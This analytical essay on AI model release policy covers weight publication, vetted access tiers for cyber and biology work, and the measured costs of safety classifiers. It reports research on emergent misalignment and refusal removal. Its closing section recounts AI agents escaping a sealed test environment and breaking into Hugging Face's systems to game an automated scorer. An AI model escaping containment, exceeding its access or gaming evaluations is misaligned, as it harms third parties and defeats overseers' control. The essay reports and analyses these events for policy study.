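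A developer can't recall model weights once it has published them, which matters most when it is unsure how dangerous the model is. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has an undiscovered harmful ability, and expects to know within a year. If it offers the model only through its own servers, it can withdraw access or add a classifier when it finds out, so the exposure lasts for months. If it has published the weights, the exposure lasts for as long as the model is useful to an attacker. Waiting has what economists call option value, because the developer can decide whether to publish after it knows more about the risk.

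Developers who don't publish a model's weights can usually offer hosted access, which already gives most customers most of what they want. So the loss of control from publishing has to be weighed against only the benefits that require open weights, such as running a model privately, altering it, or letting outside researchers inspect it. Jensen Huang's letter makes a good case that these benefits are substantial. They may well justify publishing a model with modest abilities, since losing control of it would do little harm.

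One more release often changes nothing by itself when a similar model is already public, and this is a common objection to restrictions. But each release also raises the baseline against which the next developer judges its own model. A series of small increases in capability by different companies could therefore make a very capable model available to everyone, although none of those companies would have made the whole increase alone.

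The harm from a permanent release can also be temporary. If attackers can use a public model to find a flaw in a program, the program's maintainers can do the same and repair it, after which the model is less useful to attackers. Instructions for making a pathogen don't go out of date in the same way. The argument from irreversibility is therefore stronger for biology than for much of computer security, where most of the danger comes before the repairs.

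### A lead that doesn't last

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against the view that a country has to take these risks because its rival will. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this view the "Regulation Sacrifice". It holds that each month of extra speed does more for national security than any reduction in risk from oversight, so a state should win first and fix any problems later. Abiri sets aside whether there really is a race and asks whether deregulation would deliver what its supporters promise. He identifies three promises and rejects each of them.

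The first is a lasting technological lead. Abiri answers that AI is software and spreads quickly, citing figures that show the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrinking from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. In his view, a country that gives up safety for speed makes a lasting sacrifice for an advantage that disappears within months.

The second promise is faster innovation. Abiri argues that companies hesitate when they don't know what they might be liable for, and that clear rules reduce this uncertainty. He cites a pilot of a US government framework for managing AI risk, in which 67% of participants said the framework streamlined their work. He also cites a 15% rise in funding for financial start-ups in regulatory "sandboxes", and 80% growth in European AI investment. He adds that environmental standards didn't destroy the car industry and helped to create Tesla and BYD.

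Abiri examines the third promise, greater security, over three periods. In the near term, he expects deregulation to make it easier to carry out cyberattacks and produce AI-generated disinformation. In the medium term, he thinks it would spread the ability to make biological weapons beyond a handful of state laboratories. In the long term, he fears that countries will rush to deploy systems more capable than people before anyone can control them. He argues that deregulation by one rival encourages the other to deregulate, which leaves both more exposed.

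The point about lasting leads is the most persuasive, but it also limits what safeguards can achieve. If a rival can match a model within months, safeguards against misusing that model keep the ability out of circulation for only a few months, unless the rival adopts them too. The point also won't persuade anyone who thinks a short lead could be decisive, for instance because the leader's systems could speed up its own research.

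His evidence on innovation is weaker. In a sandbox, a regulator lets firms try out products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed, so a sandbox's success is weak evidence about the effects of strict rules. The US framework is voluntary, and European investment could have grown for many reasons. These figures count against the claim that regulation always slows companies down, but they don't come close to showing that it usually speeds them up. His forecasts about security are also more confident than the evidence supports, especially his statement that deregulation "guarantees" the deployment of uncontrollable systems.

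Abiri writes about laws, while most safeguards are still a company's own choice. A law binds all of a country's developers, so none of them loses customers to a laxer domestic rival, as a company that restrains itself voluntarily could. His essay therefore supports common rules more directly than it supports one company's refusals.

He is right that the contrast between a cautious West and an unrestrained China is too simple. Beijing dropped a plan for blanket licensing from its 2023 rules on generative AI, apparently to help its industry, but it kept strict content controls and required security assessments. American companies known for caution have also used the language of the race. In its 2025 advice to the US government, Anthropic asked officials to find and remove "regulatory and procedural barriers to rapid AI deployment".

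### Whether training a model to comply changes its other behaviour

Besides misuse, some researchers worry that training a model to do harmful things may change how it behaves towards everyone.

The worry became prominent in 2025, when Jan Betley and colleagues published *Emergent Misalignment*. They fine-tuned models on examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code that the user had not asked for. The models then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to programming. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) lists malicious advice and deception among the results. The effect did not appear in models trained on secure code, or in models trained on insecure code that the user had requested for a harmless educational purpose. This suggests that the apparent intent behind the examples matters as well as their content.

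Later experiments produced the effect with other data. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, on risky financial advice and then tested it on unrelated questions:

| Measure | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 0% | 40.7% |
| Mean alignment score | 98.7 | 45.2 |
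| Honesty on the MASK test | 56.3% | 46.2% |

The researchers partly repaired the damage by shifting the altered model's internal activations, as it wrote, in a direction they had linked to honesty in the original model. Of their two methods, the one that reduced misaligned answers more brought the rate down to 20.8%, and both raised honesty above its original level. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes that other researchers have found quick ways to realign such models, but calls emergent misalignment an easy path for anyone who wants to misalign one.

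*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect appears across model families, sizes and training methods, even when fine-tuning adds very few new parameters. Its benchmark measures eight kinds of misaligned behaviour before and after fine-tuning. It pairs each harmful dataset with a similar harmless one, and measures refusals, capability and coherence separately. These controls help distinguish misalignment from other causes of a bad score, such as the extra training making a model's answers incoherent.

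Researchers still disagree about the cause. Some think fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" that the model learned from its original training data. Others emphasise the intent that the examples imply, or features of the training process.

The experiments don't show that removing refusals makes a model malicious. The models in them learned to give bad code or bad advice to people who had asked for neither, whereas a model trained to comply with harmful requests learns to do what the user wants. Betley and colleagues found that their insecure-code models behaved differently from models trained to accept harmful requests, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* likewise treats lost refusals and emergent misalignment as related but distinct failures. The harmless result with educational code also suggests that a developer could train a model for authorised security work with less risk if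 the examples make the legitimate purpose clear. Since this inference rests on one control experiment, the developer would still need to test the finished model.

Many proposals don't raise this worry, because switching off a classifier, rewriting a contract or approving a new customer involves no training. Orthogonalization, the method that Abliteration used on GLM-5.3, edits the weights directly without training the model on harmful examples, so the fine-tuning experiments are a poor guide to its side effects. The people who use it would have to test for those themselves, and nobody can make them do so once the weights are public.

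## Lifting restrictions for vetted users only

Anthropic and OpenAI now lift some safeguards for users whose identity and work they have checked, a compromise called vetted access. This lets a company answer a hospital's security team while still blocking dangerous requests from strangers, but only if it can tell the two apart.

### Why it matters who is asking

Classifiers work from text, and the purpose of dual-use work is often unclear from text alone. Anthropic gives two examples: scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and researchers isolated parts of snake venom that make blood pressure crash to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure. Anthropic adds that sophisticated attackers exploit this ambiguity by making dangerous tasks look like ordinary research.

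Vetting users provides some of the information that is missing from the text of a request. In a hypothetical example, 10,000 people ask for a working exploit, and 100 of them are criminals. If vetting admits 90% of the honest applicants and 2% of the criminals, the approved group has 8,910 honest users and two criminals. The share of criminals falls from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 4,500. Blocking the approved group would also do more damage per person, since many of its members do protective work. A developer can therefore refuse a request from the public and grant the same request from a vetted user without being inconsistent.

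In this example, vetting also turns away 990 honest people, and the two criminals it admits are probably more capable than the 98 it rejects.

### One model sold in two forms

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it at first kept from the public. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in the operating system OpenBSD and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out a programme to repair such flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Anthropic gave access to eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to over 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. It offered them up to $100 million in free usage, and in early June it added about 150 organisations.

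Meanwhile the company built classifiers for a public version. Outside testers spent over 1,000 hours trying to find a universal jailbreak and didn't succeed, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief initial test. On June 9 Anthropic released one underlying model in two forms:

- **Fable 5** went to everyone, with Opus 4.8 as the fallback for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and for attempts at distillation.
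- **Mythos 5** went to Glasswing members as an upgrade from Mythos Preview. Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for them and kept the others.

Both forms cost the same, less than half the price of Mythos Preview.

Anthropic lifts cyber and biology safeguards separately, so a penetration tester approved for cyber work still can't get help with biological viruses. Its June plan for biology was to give a small number of researchers the model without its biology and chemistry safeguards but with its cyber safeguards still on. This separation also limits the damage from a stolen account, because the thief gets access to one dangerous ability instead of several.

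### Three tiers for security work

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself, but other security professionals can now apply for access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes a scheme that at first offered one level of access to the weaker Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 6 it has had three tiers, all of which include Mythos:

| Tier | Who can apply | What it unlocks | What Anthropic asks for | Approved users |
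|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming that a flaw is real | Proof of identity, a description of the work, secure logins | No default limit |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Also evidence of past security work, background checks on staff, devices the organisation controls | Up to 75 |
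| Specialized Access | Organisations authorised to test systems such as power grids | Attacks on critical infrastructure, the most severe techniques | Also an in-depth review, carried out with the US government | Up to 25 |

Glasswing members move to the Specialized tier. Every tier still prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data, and the biology safeguards stay on. Approval covers an organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a second approval, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let those clients prompt the model.

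Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their traffic, for the usual 30 days with Mythos. The company says it logs every time a person looks at the data and doesn't train new models on it. Some customers have an exemption and can use the programme internally with no retention. Anthropic plans to replace these exemptions with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the data will sit in the customer's own cloud storage and that the customer's staff will, by default, do any human review. This suits a bank with confidential records but is a weak check on a dishonest organisation.

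### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement. AppSec Santa (2026), a site about software security, reports that OpenAI restricted its GPT-5.4-Cyber model to verified defenders on April 30, after criticising Anthropic for limiting Mythos. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access. The public gets GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders get the same model, but its classifiers block fewer of their requests. A smaller group, mainly defenders of critical infrastructure, gets GPT-5.5-Cyber for work such as penetration testing.

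OpenAI illustrates the levels with a publicly known flaw in React Server Components, a tool for building websites. When a user asked for an exploit, ordinary GPT-5.5 declined and offered defensive help, such as a scanner for vulnerable versions. For a verified defender, it wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to test it on, but declined to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5-Cyber accepted that last request, wrote a program to attack the site and tested the program on a local server.

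Nothing in the last request showed that the user had permission to attack the site, so OpenAI has to rely on its vetting and later monitoring to establish that. An identity check establishes only who the user is. The company acknowledges that wider access will require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber to be more permissive about security tasks, whereas with Mythos, Anthropic mainly changes the classifiers around a shared model. OpenAI therefore has more reason to test whether the extra training changed the model's other behaviour.

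Individuals can verify their identity online, and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Botcrawl's *OpenAI Expands Trusted Access for Cyber With GPT-5.4-Cyber for Verified Defenders*. Since June, individuals who use the most permissive models have had to turn on phishing-resistant logins, which a fake website can't capture. OpenAI has continued its Cyber series, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a "GPT-6 Cyber" among the models it compares.

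### Separate programmes for biology

In April 2026 OpenAI announced GPT-Rosalind, a specialist model for biology and drug discovery. At first only US companies could apply. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research* lists three conditions: applicants had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. In September OpenAI opened the model to eligible organisations worldwide, with published prices from October 5, according to its *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). An organisation with an Enterprise or Business agreement still has to request access, according to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*.

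OpenAI also offers selected institutions less restricted versions of its ordinary services through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*. OpenAI says it considers their biosafety and security controls before granting access.

Anthropic instead loosens the safeguards on its general models. It developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and enrolled the first participants in September, when it released Mythos 5.1. By November, life scientists could apply for Mythos 5.2. The programme also covers Opus and Sonnet models. In June, Anthropic had talked about removing the biology safeguards for approved researchers, but the finished programme keeps some, which the company designed for professional research and development. Participants who use Mythos are subject to the same 30-day retention by default.

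The programme matters most for professional research. In August, the public version of Fable still routed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a weaker model, even after Anthropic had reduced its false positives.

### Small firms, independent researchers and foreigners

Some critics think vetted access favours large companies. *Mythos the Rise of AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to reserving the models' biology capabilities for companies that can pay, because other people could use them to work on rare diseases.

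In security, this complaint was stronger in June, when only about 200 organisations had Mythos. An independent researcher with a paid subscription can now apply for Defense Access, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. AppSec Santa's author described being blocked in the morning and approved that afternoon under the earlier version of the programme. The check can therefore be quick, though one person's experience doesn't show how most applicants fare. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify for Red Team Access if it has a year-old business registration, two certified testers, public information about its services and a recent report or client reference.

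Anthropic offers its tier for penetration testing only to organisations, so freelance penetration testers can't join. The required controls also cost a small firm more, relative to its size, than they cost a bank that already has them. Reviews for that tier were taking longer than the two-week target because of high demand.

Lack of money is an easier barrier to remove than ineligibility. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic is giving open-source projects grants to patch flaws. OpenAI covers the cost of GPT-Rosalind for vetted teams working on pandemic preparedness, according to Developments Today's *OpenAI moves a specialized life sciences model into public-interest use*. Neither kind of funding helps a biologist without institutional backing.

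Foreign users' access also depends on the US government. Glasswing had members outside the United States, and SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had access. But in September, some months after US export controls interrupted access, Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to US organisations. It said it was working with the government to admit others.

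An October edition of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists an applicant's legal environment, and the risk that someone could compel access, among the factors it considers. An honest firm could therefore be unfairly disadvantaged by the country it works in. But the risk is real, because vetting a company's staff doesn't help much if a government can order the company to hand over its account.

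### Stolen accounts and misleading credentials

An attacker who can't pass the checks may try to steal the account of someone who has. Anthropic's main defences are technical. Red teams need phishing-resistant logins, and from December 15 Defense Access requires them too. Anthropic is also phasing out API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model, because anyone who copies a key can use it. The two higher tiers also have fewer accounts to steal, because the number of users is capped and only the named team may join.

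These measures do little to stop a genuine professional with bad intentions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes requests that reached Claude through a platform for life scientists, whose users included virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers tried to obscure the purpose of their work. In one case, a scientist reportedly wanted help with a grant proposal for genetically modifying a virus. An identity check would only have confirmed who these researchers were. The report shows that a post at a real institution is poor evidence of harmless intent, although it doesn't show that anyone abused a verification programme.

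A developer can still monitor the users it has vetted. Because it knows who they are, it can compare what they do with what they said they would do, and withdraw access if the two don't match. This works better when the developer keeps records, so it is weaker for customers exempt from data retention. It also can't undo what a user has already learned. These limits are a strong reason to keep some safeguards on in biology, even for approved researchers, because a single successful misuse could be catastrophic.

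### The developer as judge

Axios points out that the labs now help decide which security companies can compete, because access to the best models has become an advantage. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. The labs also profit from the models they ration.

Anthropic has a more specific conflict of interest, because it sells Claude Security, which runs on Mythos. A rival needs Anthropic's approval to sell its own scanner built on Mythos, so Anthropic decides whether its competitors may enter the market.

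A defender of the arrangement can reply that somebody has to decide who gets access, and that the developer knows the model best and is best placed to spot misuse. Published criteria also make favouritism harder. Anthropic gives applicants any lower tier they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their request, and rejected applicants can try again after seven days. But Anthropic also reviews the new application, and it reserves the right to withdraw access in its "sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies.

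Government involvement provides an outside check on the most sensitive approvals, but it gives one government influence over customers everywhere. An independent body could set the criteria and hear appeals. Anthropic suggested in April that a body with public and private members might be the ideal home for large cybersecurity projects in the medium term, but applications to the current programme still go to Anthropic.

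## How much usefulness the restrictions cost

Vetted access helps only the people a developer admits, and everyone else gets the public version. What those users lose has been measured best for Claude Fable 5, because Anthropic also sells the same model with fewer safeguards, under the name Mythos, and several outside groups tested Fable when it came out in June 2026. Their results suggest that most customers lost very little, but biologists and security specialists lost most of what made the new model better than the old one.

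### What "under 5% of sessions" measures

At launch, Anthropic reported that Fable 5's safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. It would be easy to mistake this for a false-positive rate, which is the number of harmless requests a filter blocks divided by the number of all harmless requests. The session figure measures something else:

- A session can contain one request or hundreds. If a programmer sends 200 harmless requests in an afternoon and the classifier blocks one, the whole session counts as affected, although the false-positive rate for that afternoon is only 0.5%.
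- The figure includes correct blocks. Someone who asks for ransomware and gets a fallback adds to it.
- People adapt. A virologist who gives up on Fable after a day of fallbacks adds no more sessions to the count, so the average falls even though the product hasn't improved.

Counting sessions tends to overstate the false-positive rate, and losing frustrated users tends to understate it, so 5% isn't even a reliable upper limit.

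Anthropic also uses "false positive" narrowly, to mean "uses the classifier is not intended to block", according to the system card for Fable 5.1. A penetration tester under contract with a bank might ask for an exploit. Her work is legitimate, but Anthropic intends to block requests like hers in the public version, so it doesn't count the block as a false positive, even though she can't use the model for her job.

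### What outside testers found

Testers first had to decide how to score a blocked request. In Anthropic's own apps, Claude Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place, and the programming tool Claude Code recorded the switch in a separate log. Through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach the model, a blocked request got no answer unless the tester had turned on the fallback. Testers could count only the blocks that left a trace, so they would have missed Anthropic's covert limits on AI research, which the company soon withdrew (Goldman, 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

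Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that compares AI models, tested Fable with the fallback turned on. Opus 4.8 answered in Fable's place on about 8% of tasks in the firm's Intelligence Index, a composite of ten tests, and most of those tasks were science questions. Fable still ranked first with a score of 64.9, about 5 points ahead of the best model from any other company. It also led on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, despite falling back on 9% of them. These high rankings make sense because the questions that fell back still went to Opus 4.8, which was itself one of the strongest models available.

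Vals AI, another testing firm, scored the same answers in two ways, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from Andrew Ng's education company, DeepLearning.AI. When Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions, Fable scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and ranked second. When Vals counted every refusal as a failure, Fable scored 55.56% and ranked 94th. On the firm's overall index, which covers economically useful work, the same change lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%.

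The difference between the two GPQA scores, about 38 points, is the share of questions that Fable refused and Opus then got right. Fable can't have refused more than the 44% of questions it failed under the stricter scoring, so the classifiers blocked between about 38% and 44% of a standard science exam. Opus answered most of the blocked questions correctly, so the fallback made up for most of the refusals. In a program without the fallback, the same safeguards made one of the world's best science models fail nearly half the test.

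Agents' Last Exam, which tests whether a model can carry out long tasks on its own, reported that Fable refused about 35% of the tasks, often because the classifiers mistook ordinary science for "cybersecurity or biology", and that Opus took over partway through. Fable passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled alone. The pass rate was 17.6% on the tasks where Opus took over, but those tasks may have been harder. Over the whole test, Fable with its fallback passed 22.0%, against 24.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 also led by 23.8% to 22.8% on the tasks that Fable handled alone, so the safeguards explain at most part of Fable's deficit.

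Long tasks give a classifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose a task takes 200 steps and the classifier wrongly blocks one harmless step in a thousand. If the errors are independent, about 18% of such tasks will be blocked at least once. A false-positive rate too low to notice in a short chat can therefore be a serious nuisance when a model is left working overnight. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’: Anthropic reopens biology on its top model* describes users whose sessions stopped mid-task after a harmless request.

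The restrictions also have drawbacks that these scores don't measure. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a test of abstract reasoning, declined to run its verified evaluations on Fable because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's private questions for 30 days. The Decoder noted that customers still pay for requests that fall back.

### A few fields bear most of the cost

The share of blocked work varied enormously with the subject:

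| Test of Fable 5, June 2026 | What it covers | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA | Professional office work | 2% |
| Intelligence Index | Ten tests of mixed work and knowledge | About 8% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Difficult academic questions | 9% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Long tasks with checkable results | About 35% |
| GPQA Diamond, run by Vals AI | Graduate-level science | 38% to 44%, from the two scores |
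| Biology and cybersecurity questions, run by Vals AI | The restricted subjects | Nearly 100% |

The pattern arises because Anthropic built the classifiers to screen for particular subjects, chiefly computer security, biology and chemistry. Biologists raise these subjects all day, but they are far outnumbered by customers such as accountants, who almost never do. An average over all customers therefore mostly reflects people who rarely raise them.

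A critic who quotes the GPQA result and a defender who quotes the overall index are both describing the same product accurately. Anyone deciding whether to keep the safeguards should consider the value of the work they block as well as the amount. A new drug candidate may be worth more than a great many spreadsheets, and Anthropic says biology and medicine are where AI has the greatest opportunity to do good.

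The cost also spills over into neighbouring fields. The cleanest evidence is from Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks in areas such as physics simulation, formal proofs and code for graphics chips. Anthropic tested both versions of its September model, and the blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, drew attention to the gap between them:

| Model | Points behind Mythos 5.1 | Score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
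|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | None | 60.9% |
| Fable 5.1 | 5.1 | 55.8% |
| Opus 5 | 8.6 | 52.3% |
| Fable 5 | 18.9 | 42.0% |

Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, so the 5.1-point gap between their scores can't come from a difference in underlying ability. Anthropic attributes the gap to tasks where its cyber safeguards intervened, but paddo points out that none of the listed subjects is cybersecurity. The gap equals three or four tasks out of 66, and each score has a standard error of about two points, so its exact size is uncertain. Anthropic also ran this test with an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so paying customers may have lost less performance.

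Even so, 5.1 points is a large part of the advantage that customers pay extra for. Mythos 5.1 beat Opus 5, a cheaper Anthropic model from the same summer, by 8.6 points. Fable 5.1 beat it by only 3.5, so on this test the safeguards removed more than half of the advantage of buying the top model. Opus 5 had already scored 61 on the Intelligence Index to Fable 5's 60, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. Opus 5 answers biology questions without falling back, because Anthropic considers it less dangerous in that field. The one-point difference could have other causes, but a customer who wanted help with biology could pay less for Opus 5 and face fewer restrictions.

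Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions. His account covers only his own company's customers and includes no figures.

### Trained refusals cost much less than classifiers

The classifiers account for most of this loss. Anthropic measures the model's own trained refusals separately, with the classifiers off. For each model it uses a set of harmless requests on sensitive subjects and a set of harmful ones, covering 16 policy areas in seven languages. It runs them through the API with no standing instructions, and then on its consumer site, claude.ai, where the company adds instructions about safety. Anthropic reports these results:

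| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests handled safely, API | Harmful requests handled safely, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 96.67% | 99.20% |

These figures are unusually useful because they cover both kinds of error for the same safeguard. The instructions on claude.ai cut the share of harmful requests that Fable 5.1 helped with from about 5.3% to 0.5%, and raised needless refusals from zero to about one in 300. That seems worthwhile under almost any plausible estimate of the harm a needless refusal does.

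The table also suggests that a model can be safer without refusing more harmless requests. On claude.ai, Sonnet 5 refused more than four times as many harmless requests as Fable 5.1 and handled slightly fewer harmful ones safely. A more capable model may be better at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, although four models are too few to establish a pattern.

Anthropic wrote and graded the test, and real users' requests are probably messier than its examples. All four models are Claude models, so the results can't show whether OpenAI's or Google's products refuse more legitimate requests than Anthropic's. A fair comparison would send the same harmless requests to each company's finished product with its classifiers switched on, because testing only the underlying models would miss the safeguard that reduced Fable's usefulness the most.

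### Why Anthropic blocks requests that are probably harmless

Many of Fable's false positives came from its deliberate safety margin. In a hypothetical example, a classifier estimates the chance that each request is part of an attack, and the developer blocks every request above a chosen threshold. A threshold of 50% blocks only requests that are more likely than not to be harmful, while lowering it to 2% also blocks requests that are up to 98% likely to be harmless. The safety margin is the band between 2% and 50%, and lowering the threshold further would widen it.

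A wide margin makes sense if the classifier's estimates are unreliable and attackers try to fool it. By disguising a request, an attacker may lower its score from 90% to 20%, which gets it past the higher threshold but not the lower one. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model. Even responding to a break-in and debugging, which Anthropic regards as benign, can fall inside it.

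In its defence, the company estimates that holding Fable back until the classifiers were more precise would have delayed the release by weeks or months. On this view, programmers got a better model sooner, and a biologist whose questions went to Opus 4.8 was no worse off than before Fable existed.

This is a fair answer to the claim that Fable's launch harmed biologists, but it doesn't settle whether the margin was the right size. If a much smaller margin would have stopped almost as many attacks, the biologist missed out on two months of better help for very little gain in safety. The answer also gets weaker the longer the margin stays in place, because a temporary precaution that lasts for years is effectively a permanent part of the product.

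Outside pressure can also widen the safety margin. When Anthropic reviewed the Amazon finding that led to the export controls in June, it found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could identify the same flaws. The company concluded that the technique had reached only into the safety margin, but it still trained the stricter classifier. By its own account, then, more harmless coding requests were flagged in order to block something attackers could already get from other models.

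### The cost fell within months

Anthropic reduced the blocks in stages, but it published much less about the attacks that its classifiers miss than about the harmless requests they let through:

| Change | Reported reduction | Published evidence on missed attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Biology classifier, August 2026 | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | A statement that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research |
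| Cyber classifier in Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 60% fewer false positives | Tests on harmful examples and against an automated attacker |
| Fable 5.2, November 2026 | About 55% fewer blocks of all kinds in early testing | A statement that the safeguards were as robust as before |

Anthropic gave no false-negative rate for the August change. This is the biggest gap in the evidence, because a missed attack could do the most damage in biology. The company may have good reasons to keep the details from attackers, but outsiders then have to trust that the improvement did not reduce safety.

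The evidence for Fable 5.1 is better. Anthropic reports that the new cyber classifiers caught practically all of the harmful examples in its own collection. In a harder test, an AI model without safeguards played the attacker. It could send Fable up to 400 messages, see which ones the classifiers blocked, and return to an earlier point in the conversation to try something else. Fable 5.1 resisted about as well as Fable 5 had, so the fall in false positives probably came mostly from more accurate classifiers. Anthropic ran both tests itself, though, and real attackers may use methods that its automated one didn't.

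ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* reports the 60% as a fall in false positives, while Axios reports that some users could see about 60% fewer cyber interventions per session. If false positives fell by 60% and the classifier kept all its correct blocks, total interventions would fall by about 60% only if nearly all of them had been false alarms, which may well be true for ordinary programmers. But Anthropic also began allowing everyone to look for flaws in source code, which removed some blocks it had previously intended.

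The outside figures for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 can't be compared directly either. Artificial Analysis reported that fallbacks affected about 8% of tasks for Fable 5, whereas for Fable 5.1 it reported that fallback models wrote about 4% of the output on its index. One task can produce far more text than another, so these figures don't show that fallbacks halved. Anthropic quoted the 85% reduction in biology blocks again in September, probably referring to the August change rather than a further one.

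Anthropic kept strong cyber and biology safeguards on Fable 5.2 in November and cut its price by a fifth. The lower price makes the remaining blocks a little easier to tolerate. Retuning the safeguards mostly helped people Anthropic had never meant to block, but professional virologists and penetration testers still need Mythos.

### How many false alarms one caught attack is worth

An illustrative calculation shows why the missing false-negative rate matters so much. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are malicious and 999,900 are harmless. The developer can choose between two filters:

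| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of malicious requests caught | 99% | 95% |
| Malicious requests missed | 1 | 5 |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 5% | 0.75% |
| Harmless requests blocked | 49,995 | About 7,499 |

Malicious requests are so rare that almost everything either filter blocks is harmless. Filter A does much better than Filter B on attacks alone, but only about one in 500 of the requests it blocks is an attack, compared with one in 80 for Filter B.

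Switching from A to B frees about 42,496 harmless requests and misses four more attacks. Dividing one by the other gives the break-even point:

42,496 ÷ 4 ≈ 10,600

Filter A is therefore better only if a missed attack costs more than about 10,600 times as much as a blocked harmless request. If a block costs $20, as in the earlier example of a biology classifier, a missed attack has to cost more than about $212,000 on average.

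Many attempted crimes would cause much smaller losses than that. A missed request for a crude phishing email may cause no loss, because the email fails or the criminal could have written it himself. Filter B is better for these requests. But if a pandemic would cost $10 trillion, the average loss per missed request exceeds $212,000 if even one in 47 million leads to a pandemic that wouldn't otherwise have happened. A developer could sensibly use Filter A for biology and Filter B for most of computer security.

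The break-even point depends heavily on how many attacks Filter B catches. If it catches 98 of the 100, switching lets through only one more attack, and the break-even point rises to about 42,500. If it catches 90, switching lets through nine more, and the break-even point falls to about 4,700. Knowing only that a retuned classifier blocks 85% fewer harmless requests, as Filter B does here, isn't enough to tell which case applies.

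Attackers can also try again. If each attempt were independent, someone who made ten would get at least one past Filter A about 10% of the time and past Filter B about 40% of the time. The gap may be smaller in practice, because real attempts aren't independent and a developer can close an account after a few suspicious requests. Still, repeated attempts are a reason for developers to judge a filter against someone who keeps trying, as Anthropic did with its automated attacker, and to be wary of a catch rate measured on single requests.

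## Whether restrictions hamper defenders more than attackers

Some false alarms do far more harm than others. An accountant whose question goes to a weaker model loses a minute, but a security team refused help while an intruder is inside its network may lose data. Critics such as Andrew Ng therefore think safeguards hamper defenders more than attackers. Both critics and supporters of safeguards cite the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face.

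### The break-in at Hugging Face

In early July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model that the company never intended to release. OpenAI wanted to measure the most they could do, so it had reduced their refusals of cyber requests and switched off the classifiers that screen its public products. The models ran as agents, carrying out long tasks without supervision, in an environment that OpenAI had tried to seal off from the internet. Some of them got out and, between July 11 and 13, broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.

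About 700 AI agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to carry out. OpenAI asked two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour, and *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports their findings. The agents could already produce the test's answers by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked, so that they could make it accept those answers. The attack gained them nothing, because OpenAI's scorer didn't run the check they were trying to get past.

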